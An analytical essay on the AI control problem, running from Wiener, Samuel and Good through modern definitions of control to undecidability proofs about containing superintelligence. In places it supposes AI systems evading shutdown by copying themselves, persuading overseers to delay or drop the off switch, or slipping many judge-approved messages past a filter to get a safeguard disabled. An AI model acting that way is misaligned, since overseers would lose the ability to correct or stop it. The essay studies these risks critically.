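# Going ahead with powerful AI without assured control: the limits of human control over created systems, and what would justify confidence

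## The question and where it came from

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether people can keep authority over machines that outperform them, and how they should act while they do not know. At the end of 2026, it is a practical question. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned that advances in AI could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control the results. In November, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "People should always be in control of the future", The Tribune reported. Both companies continued to release more advanced models. No leading developer publicly claims to know how to guarantee human control over systems far more capable than people.

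### Turing, Wiener, Samuel and Good

Fear of rule by machines predates the computer. *TASRA* (2023), a study of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, finds it first in fiction, beginning with the English writer Samuel Butler in 1863, and only later among scientists such as Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year. In it, Turing left open whether people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that "even if we could", the species would feel greatly humbled.

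Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked whether people would know when to interfere with a machine. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), grew out of a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. It attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that its makers can therefore always interfere and change its course. Wiener granted that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine that works much faster than a person may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism that arrives then has no effect. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

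Wiener's evidence came from checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program scores each legal move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews finished games and changes the weights to favour whatever went with winning. According to Wiener, learning programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, so their makers no longer had "completely effective control" over them.

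Wiener argued that people may fail to stop a machine that goes wrong because human action depends on feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but lack the information he needs to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

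From this Wiener concluded, in the sentence that later writers quote most, that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. The purpose has to be right at the outset only where correction fails, because someone who can watch a machine, stop it and try again can correct a badly stated purpose. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the nation did not survive.

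Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes his program as apparently the first self-learning program in the world. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old alarms over new technology, quotes his argument that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

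Four years later, the magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) gave Samuel's reasoning at more length. He expected programs to modify their own rules, and even to design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He reasoned that people would have to understand still more themselves to do this, and so would necessarily stay on top. Samuel did not think that losing to his own program undermined this argument. He explained that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He seems not to have noticed that this explanation supports Wiener's concern that people would catch the errors of such a fast machine too late.

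In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener came back to the point with Samuel's program as his example. Suppose the program starts by weighting three features of a position in the ratio 9:4:4 and, after reviewing its games, moves to 10:3:2. It has then turned itself into a different player. One may say that the designer built all this into it, and Wiener agreed that in one sense he did. But the designer need not have foreseen the new habits, and had he foreseen them all he should have had no trouble winning. (Wiener added that Samuel could beat the program again after some instruction and practice; Burck, writing in the same year, has the program beating him consistently.)

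Samuel and Wiener largely agreed that a machine follows its program, works fast and can surprise its author, but they disagreed about how much understanding and control the author has. Samuel thought nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence, so control would grow along with the power of the machines. Wiener thought people could build a machine first and understand it afterwards. Samuel's remark that machines lack a will counts against one passage in the 1960 article, where Wiener likened intelligent machines to clever slaves and wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." It doesn't answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by following his orders. Wiener therefore had the better argument about foresight, but the checkers program is much weaker evidence about control than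 he wanted, since Samuel could lose every game and still switch off the computer whenever he liked.

Samuel still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) noted that in 1952 Wiener himself had attributed the danger to human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will of the machine. Samuel thought that was still correct. He wrote that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Twenty years without serious trouble are some evidence for Samuel's view, but only about the machines of those years, and Wiener had warned about what would happen if machines came to operate at a higher and higher level.

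I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked what would happen at the top of that scale. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1966), in an article that most writers date to 1965, stated the argument more precisely. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention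 people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is odd because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would need to trust its answer before they had the means of making it trustworthy. Good's argument also undermines Samuel's position. Samuel allowed that machines might design stronger machines once people had shown them how, but on Good's account people would have to show them only once.

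### How developers make a modern AI system

Samuel admitted one possible exception to the rule that people stay in control. A machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its makers. Researchers were already building small devices whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, including the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron. According to Burck, Samuel guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain this way was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He added that people's control over such a machine would increase to the extent that their understanding of it did.

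Today's leading AI models descend from devices like the Perceptron rather than from hand-written rules, though nobody has copied a brain. Such a model is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights. They feed the model a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next and measure the error. The training program then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this over a large share of the world's written text. In later stages, people or other programs score the model's answers and its attempts at tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

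Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the scoring rule, but they do not write the procedure that the finished model follows to answer a question or repair software. So far they can work out only parts of that procedure from the weights. In a checkers program like Samuel's, each weight stood for something with a name, such as mobility, whereas a single weight in a modern model usually stands for nothing that anyone can name. Samuel's maxim that nothing comes out that nobody put in is still true of such a system in the sense that Wiener allowed, but it is even less reassuring than it was in 1960, because people now put in mostly data and a scoring rule.

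An AI agent is a model that can act as well as answer. Software around the model gives it a goal and tools that may let it run commands on a computer, browse the web or send messages. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, often for hundreds of steps without a person looking. Wiener's mismatch of speeds applies directly, since an agent can take many steps in the time its supervisor needs to read about a single step.

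Good's ultraintelligent machine is now called superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its makers, or humanity, want. Wiener's worry about the purpose put into the machine is a worry about alignment. A system's aims here are the results its behaviour steers towards, which leaves open whether it has a will in Samuel's sense. Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, watch a system and can correct or stop it. Cutting the power, Turing's example, is a crude form of oversight. Containment isolates a system so that it can act on the outside world only as its keepers permit. A developer may rely on several of these together, and one can fail without the others failing. For example, sound containment may keep a badly aligned system from doing damage, and a well aligned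 system may be safe without containment.

### The argument

Wiener's doubts about correction and Good's about what comes after the first ultraintelligent machine lead to an argument with four premises.

1. People may be unable to constrain sufficiently powerful AI, that is, to set limits on what it can do that hold whatever it aims at.
2. A powerful system that nobody can constrain could do irreversible harm.
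3. Nobody should go ahead confidently with something that may do irreversible harm unless there is good reason to think it controllable.
4. There is no such reason yet.

If all four premises are true, nobody should at present go ahead confidently with building such systems. The premises are weaker than they may look. Premise 1 is only that people "may be unable" to control the systems, so a critic can't refute it by finding a hole in some proof that control is impossible, and has to show that people will manage. Premise 3 rules out only going ahead confidently, so someone could accept it and still go ahead with misgivings because every alternative seems worse. Wiener made a similar point earlier, when he called it a naive assumption that the faster people rush to employ new powers, the better. Premise 4 is limited to a particular time, and new evidence could make it false.

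Each premise has opponents. Samuel rejected premise 1 because he held that people would always understand more than the machines they instruct. By contrast, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) claims that mathematics limits how far people can use one AI to guarantee that another will cause no catastrophe. Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) concludes that AI is no "threat to man", which is hard to reconcile with premise 2. Pessimists Archive names the French computer scientist Yann LeCun as a present-day expert who disputes the alarm about AI.

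Surprisingly, Good's article counts against premise 3. It opens with a sentence that, as Gizmodo points out, people who quote him nearly always omit: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If that is so, waiting for assurance may itself do irreversible harm. The developers' practice contradicts premise 4 most directly. According to The Tribune, Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control. A company that accepts this condition and keeps training must believe it has such a case.

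## What it means to control something one has made

Altman's condition for training an AI system, a strong case that it will remain under human control, means little without a definition of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss the loss of control at length rarely define it. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are certain to be met anyway do not count, so humanity does not control the sunrise, even though it could make the sunrise its goal and would get it every morning. Getting what one wants by luck does not count either, so someone who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the result.

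Chin and colleagues define control more broadly than everyday speech, where it means one thing directing another. Their definition is about whether people get what they set out to get. Command over a machine is only one means to that end and may not be enough, just as a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

### Four requirements

Anyone in control must be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues imagine a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can take another road, book a later flight or, if a storm has hit his destination, give up the trip. If he sticks to his original route whatever happens, he misses his flight and loses the holiday because he cannot drop a small goal to save a larger one.

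Whoever controls something also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and reads again. The loop can break at any point. A lorry driver may have the sun in his eyes, or see the obstacle but be too drunk to decide to avoid it, or decide correctly and find that his brakes have failed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The loop also fails with Wiener's fast machine, which finishes before its owner has decided what to do.

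A controller also needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses, strong and quick enough, to handle whatever the environment may do. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail however powerful the heater is.

Finally, if the means of control have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of whoever uses them. A delivery company doesn't need to care whether its driver wants to learn the guitar, but if he drives off with the goods, he is in control and the company isn't. Bonuses help only to the extent that they reward the right thing. If the company pays for scanned barcodes, the driver may scan them and keep the parcels. This requirement is in tension with variety, because a driver with more discretion can solve more unexpected problems but also has more ways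 to work against his employer.

Nobody meets all four requirements completely, so control comes in degrees. It also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. For example, a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

On this account, people lose control when any one of the four requirements fails, even if the machine doesn't gain the control they had, as people usually imagine. Fake evidence now takes little effort to generate and a lot to check, so it can overwhelm a court that coped well when forgery was harder. The court loses control because it has run out of variety, although the software that made the evidence has no aims against it and gains nothing. People can also lose variety themselves. In a trial that Chin and colleagues cite, participants practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which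 the experimenters then withdrew without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

Everyone can lose control at once, so control is not zero-sum. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so one failure could disable many firms at the same time.

Such a wide definition covers both a backlogged court and the end of human civilisation. The argument about irreversible harm requires a narrower one, in which people lose control of a system when they can no longer correct or stop it. The loss is irreversible if they cannot regain that ability.

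The definition also has a gap, because people can meet it by wanting little. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when someone gives up at the first setback or swaps productive goals for worse ones. But they leave the judgment of what is plausibly attainable to whoever sets the goals and to the context. A population that a superintelligence kept comfortable, and that had learned to want only what the machine allowed, would regularly set goals and reach them. Most people would deny that such a population was in control, which suggests that the range of goals open to people matters as well as how often they succeed.

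### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, presented his idea of requisite variety as a game for two players in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The disturber picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome, and the regulator wants it to be the same every time.

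Suppose the table has 12 rows, one for each disturbance, and 3 columns, one for each response, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each response then produces any given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the regulator can get that outcome for at most 3 of the 12. Over all 12 disturbances, at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes therefore remain possible, whichever responses he chooses. To guarantee a single outcome, he would need at least 12 responses, including one that produces that outcome for each disturbance.

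If one measures variety, V, in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example, log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or 4 outcomes. Ashby stressed that no new device could overturn this law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. For the same reason, the law cannot be used to determine which table describes people and a particular machine.

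A person may still be able to control a machine that has more moves than they do, because the result depends on the condition about columns. Ashby relaxed that condition. If an outcome may appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log k, and with k = 4, 3 responses may be enough to deal with all 12 disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web, also rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller must always match the variety of what it controls. Their counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

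An off switch is a response of this kind. It stops an ordinary machine whatever the machine is doing, so a single response covers thousands of disturbances. But a machine that can copy itself elsewhere, or persuade its keeper to wait, can prevent the switch from stopping it, and the law then limits the keeper's control again. A stopped machine also can't do what people built it to do, so someone whose only reliable response is to switch it off can limit the damage but has little control in the sense of getting what he wants.

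### A passenger tells his car to stop

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes kinds of control by how much the machine decides. In his example, a passenger asks a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car takes him to a gym because it infers that a workout would do him good.

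Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people have to choose between control and safety along this scale. Human orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malevolent, so a machine that obeys them is unsafe. A machine that decides for people may keep them safe, but it takes away their control. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

This is wrong at the start of the scale. A passenger who says "stop" in fast traffic rarely wants to stand still there, so a car that pulls over first gives him both more safety and more of what he wanted. The next step, to aligned control, depends on whether the software guesses correctly why he asked. If he smelled smoke, a car that carries on to the rest stop is less safe than one that pulls over, and further from what he wanted. Safety therefore does not necessarily rise as the machine decides more,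 because it depends on how well the machine interprets the person and the situation.

The scale also combines two things, how freely a machine interprets an order and who makes the final decision. Suppose two cars use the same software to guess what passengers mean, but only one obeys when the passenger says "no, here". Both interpret his orders equally freely, but he is in control only in the car that obeys the correction. Even the trip to the gym does little harm if he can send the car home again.

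Yampolskiy is right that dangerous orders force a choice between control and safety. If a passenger tells a car to drive into a crowd, the car can obey, which is unsafe, or refuse, in which case the passenger does not control it. No design avoids this, so one person's complete control is incompatible with complete safety for everyone else. But considerable control may still be compatible with considerable safety. Yampolskiy replies that where the existence of humanity is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet a 1% risk of extinction is much better than a 50% risk, so his case must rest on his separate arguments that nobody can fully control a superintelligence.

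### Two stricter standards

Campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. The opinion paper *Who is controlling whom* says the demand is meant to keep people morally responsible when decisions in war, policing or disaster relief put lives at stake. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that, for anything the system does, at least one identifiable person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for what it did.

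The car that stops on the highway fails the tracking condition because it responds to the passenger's words but not to his reasons. A soldier who approves every target on a screen without any idea how the software chose it fails the tracing condition. Having a person operate the system is therefore not enough for control, and it isn't always necessary, because a system may respond to the right reasons while nobody is operating it.

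Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, thinks control requires more direct powers. His essay *Control Inversion* lists five requirements for meaningful human control. Roughly, people must be able to understand the system (comprehensibility), change what it pursues (goal modification), limit what it does (behavioural boundaries), reverse its decisions (decision override) and switch it off (emergency shutdown). He argues that people could not have such control over a superintelligence.

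A system can meet one standard and fail the other. An AI that reliably acts on good human reasons, and whose makers understand it and answer for it, meets the tracking and tracing conditions, but it fails Aguirre's test if nobody can stop it any more. A crude weapon in the hands of a reckless crew may have all five of his properties and still respond to none of the reasons that ought to govern its use. Aguirre's powers are a safeguard in case the makers have misjudged their system, which is the case that matters for irreversible harm. But his list is demanding. An employer can't read an employee's mind or rewrite his goals, and still has a fair amount of control over what the firm does. Similarly, a system that lacks one of the five properties may be harder to control without being out of control.

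A shutdown switch is useful only if the overseer makes good decisions about when to use it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) account for this in how they describe corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. They require the system to follow its overseer's instructions and also not to influence those instructions inappropriately. Without the second requirement, a system could leave the switch intact and talk its overseer out of pressing it. They define a variant, shutdown instructability, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user. But developers have to produce this disposition in the system and then verify it, whereas a fuse works whatever the machine's disposition.

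### A thermostat, a horse, a grown child and a company

The fuse is a constraint, and constraints are easy to confuse with containment, alignment, oversight or trust. Trust here means relying on something that one could not check or stop if it went wrong. A thermostat requires almost no trust. The heater's maximum power constrains it at every setting, its wiring contains it by connecting it only to the heater, anyone who feels cold can oversee it, and one aligns it by turning a dial.

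A horse is much stronger than its rider and has aims of its own. A high fence contains the horse whatever its aims. Reins are a means of oversight rather than a constraint. They work only because training has taught the horse to respond, and a bolting horse can ignore them. Riders still manage to control horses, which shows that a controller need not be the stronger party. This is limited reassurance about AI, because riders are far better than horses at planning, and people may not have that advantage over a powerful AI.

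Parents bring up a child who may become cleverer than they are. Once he has grown up they can't constrain or contain him, and whatever oversight remains depends on his consent. If he visits every Sunday, he does so because their upbringing succeeded or because he is fond of them. They have alignment, and they rely on it by trust. Oddly, on the definition of Chin and colleagues they may even count as being in control of the Sunday visits, since they set a goal and reliably achieve it. Their success lasts exactly as long as his goodwill. (Few people would want parents to have more control than that, but whether it is good to control others is a separate question.)

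A company is perhaps the closest match to a powerful AI, since it can do far more than any of its shareholders and none of them understands all of it. Shareholders align the managers with share options and oversee them through audits, votes and the power to dismiss the board. This oversight is slow and depends on figures that the managers supply. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people often conflate oversight with control, which they define as happening in advance or in real time. By that definition, shareholders who read last year's accounts do not control what the company did last year, although they can influence what it does next. Company law also limits what managers are allowed to do, which is weaker than limiting what they are able to do. It works because courts and police enforce it, and they are more powerful than almost any company. Nobody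 has yet named an institution that could enforce limits on a superintelligence in the same way.

Researchers usually divide methods for controlling superintelligence in the same way. Yampolskiy describes capability control as covering restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires. Motivational control means designing the system not to want to cause harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. If so, people who build a superintelligence will eventually be in the position of the parents.

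### Four meanings of "cannot be controlled"

Someone who says that people cannot control advanced AI may mean that they cannot control it perfectly. That is certainly true, but people cannot control thermostats perfectly either, and this is not a reason to stop making thermostats.

He may mean that nobody can prove that they will control it. Such a proof is possible for a simple program, such as Yampolskiy's example of a tic-tac-toe player, which one can verify line by line. Nobody has anything comparable for a large AI model. But nobody has proved that riders can control horses either, and the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that someone has derived a contradiction from stated axioms or merely "I can't see any way to do that."

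A third possibility is that people can control it for a time but not forever. Even small yearly risks add up. If the chance of losing control is p each year, independently of other years, the chance of losing it at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this is about 63% over a century. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays below 2% over any number of years. Lasting control thus requires the yearly risk to fall quickly enough to keep the total low, even as the systems become more capable.

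In the most extreme sense, a system is uncontrollable if nothing people do makes the outcome they want more likely. This is very hard to establish even for a superintelligence that no one could correct once it was running, because its designers' choices about how to build it might still affect what it aims at.

The first premise of the argument, that people may be unable to constrain sufficiently powerful AI, can support the conclusion without this last claim. If the harm is irreversible, a single lapse in control is enough, so the argument requires only that control is unlikely to last as long as the systems do.

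## Arguments that control is impossible in principle

Some writers argue that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically or logically impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that control is unlikely to last. Most of the mathematical arguments start from Turing's 1936 result about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to end. The halting problem is to find a single method that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop.

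Running a program and waiting cannot always show whether it will stop, because a program that is still running may stop in the next second or never. Even tiny programs can run for a very long time before stopping. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions an abstract machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴.

Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed as a program called Halt, it would be easy to write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program, uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Contrary runs for ever if Halt's output is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs for ever". When Contrary is given its own text, either output is therefore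 wrong, so Halt cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no method answers it correctly in every case.

This does not mean that some program's behaviour must stay unknown. People can settle particular cases, sometimes with great effort. In 2016 about 40 of the five-state machines still had no proof that they never stop, and by 2024 an online collaboration had settled all of them.

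In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property that depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do. Rice's theorem doesn't cover features of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting.

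The proof shows that answering the other question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it correctly doubles numbers. Given a program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, doubles whatever number the user typed. The new program doubles numbers only if P stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether P stops.

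### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues (preprint 2016, journal version 2021) use the same trick with harm in place of doubling. They describe a superintelligence as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. They generously assume that people can write a perfectly reliable control strategy in a programming language, and ask whether this would guarantee containment.

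The strategy needs two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. It must do this without letting R act on the world, because the check itself must be harmless. Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

1. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops on I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
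2. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out HarmHumans, an instruction that does harm and takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
4. If Harm worked for every program, one could therefore use it on HaltHarm to find out whether T stops, for any T and I.
5. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Neither can Control, because whether it blocks a program would reveal the same answer.

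The result so far applies to programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language must include HarmHumans. The superintelligence could then act as HaltHarm itself, receiving T and I as part of its data about the world.

This is the weakest step, because a machine that can run any program need not act harmfully on the result. A superintelligence could run any program and report what happened, but never harm anyone whatever the outcome. It would meet the assumption, yet for this R the correct value of Harm is FALSE for every D, and a one-line program can return it. Finding out that the machine is like this may be very hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible. The proof would apply to a particular machine only if that machine's conduct depended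 on the outcome of arbitrary calculations, as HaltHarm's does.

The paper's discussion is more cautious than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not trigger a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They say only that it is not obvious whether superintelligence would be similarly safe in practice.

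Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence depends on more than inputs and outputs. If ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if its replies were the same. Containment may also depend on more than inputs and outputs. A machine could write a secret into its memory, where someone might read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable. Containment could still be undecidable for another reason, and Fox accepts that it is undecidable if defined by outputs alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. The mathematics is sound, but its relevance to the systems people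 might build is less certain.

### What a cautious guard costs

The theorem rules out a guard that always reaches a decision, never lets a harmful program through and never blocks a harmless one. The proof fails without the last requirement. A guard that blocks everything is safe but useless. A better one might spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, then run the program if it finds one and block it if it doesn't. This guard always finishes and, provided its reasoning is sound, lets nothing harmful through.

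It does block some harmless programs. There must be infinitely many of them, because if there were finitely many, someone could add them to a list of exceptions and have a perfect guard, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem doesn't establish whether people would want to run any of the blocked programs. The machine would lose little of its usefulness if the guard blocked only contrived programs like HaltHarm, but most of it if the guard could never clear a plan for treating a new disease.

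Developers can also choose what they build. Nobody can check every possible program, but someone who designs a program to be checkable can often prove what it will do, which is the aim of formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They say a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any program, and would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think these features are unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

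The point about the language proves little, since people also write simple, fully verifiable programs in Turing-complete languages. The point about the world is much stronger, because the designers of a train scheduler can list nearly everything that may happen on the tracks, but nobody can do that for an epidemic. However, this is a judgment about how useful a checkable machine could be, not part of the proof. The judgment may well be right, and without it the proof has little bearing on real developers.

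### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, and recommend building the desired property in from the start. They assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. Developers would start with a finite set of components that provably have the property and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. They could then build infinitely many different systems, all of which would have the property.

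They work out the case of halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input, so it always stops, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If an input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker could in principle run the network on every one and apply the judge to each result. Alignment is then decidable, but the check is impractical because there are 2³²⁰ possible inputs of just 40 characters, at 8 bits each, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

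Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and if it rejects one, the system returns a stock reply that the judge is known to approve. This guarantees that every output the system returns will pass, but it takes extra computing time and somewhat reduces accuracy. The theorem doesn't rule out this method because the filter checks each output after it is produced and doesn't have to predict it.

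It works only if there is an output to examine, and an agent that keeps calling the same network in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest penalising an agent that runs too long by more than the total reward it could earn, but this would only discourage long runs, not guarantee that the agent stops.

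Provably aligned systems of this kind exist, because a program that gives the same approved reply to everything is one of them. The paper doesn't show whether any of them would be as capable as the systems that people worry about. As Melo and colleagues stress, halting makes a system's alignment checkable but doesn't make the system aligned. A missile, for example, also reaches a final state after a finite number of steps. The filter can't be more reliable than its judge, and they acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that sees one output at a time might approve a hundred friendly messages that together persuade an engineer to switch off a safeguard. An agent that has to stop also can't carry out long projects unless someone keeps restarting it, which brings back the loop.

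### All finite computers at once

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A computer with M bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If it hasn't stopped after 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable for any isolated real computer, but this solution is useless in practice because the number of states is so large. For a million bits, a tiny memory by present standards, that number has about 300,000 digits.

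Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that finiteness does not remove undecidability either. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no method can tell, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, and first-order logic is the standard language for describing structures.

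No algorithm can tell, for every statement, whether some finite structure fits it, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete record of its run, in which each moment follows from the one before by the program's rules and the program stops at the end. A finite structure fits that statement only if the program stops. Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible configurations of hardware and surroundings, and concludes that no algorithm can certify an AI as safe in all of them.

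The paper grants that a single fixed configuration is decidable by exhaustive search, though the search may be hopelessly slow. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to search. Since developers run their systems on particular computers, it is not clear why they would need a certificate that covers every possible computer. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system may turn into a configuration that nobody has checked. But this makes the question undecidable again only if the system can grow without limit. A given amount of memory can hold only finitely many configurations, however the system rewrites itself, so capping its hardware keeps the question decidable. The search would still take far too long, and the system could never grow beyond the cap.

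The preprint also has a theorem about self-modification, modeled as a rule that turns every program into a successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm could tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor.

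This does not follow. Suppose the rule replaces every program with one that never produces output, which the theorem's conditions require us to count as unsafe. The theorem applies to this rule, yet the successor of every safe program is obviously unsafe. The inference does hold for some other rules, so the result is a reason for caution about certain kinds of self-modification, not a limit on all of them. Developers could also permit only changes that come with a proof of safety. The preprint accepts that restricting the changes can avoid the theorem, though this would rule out some self-improvement.

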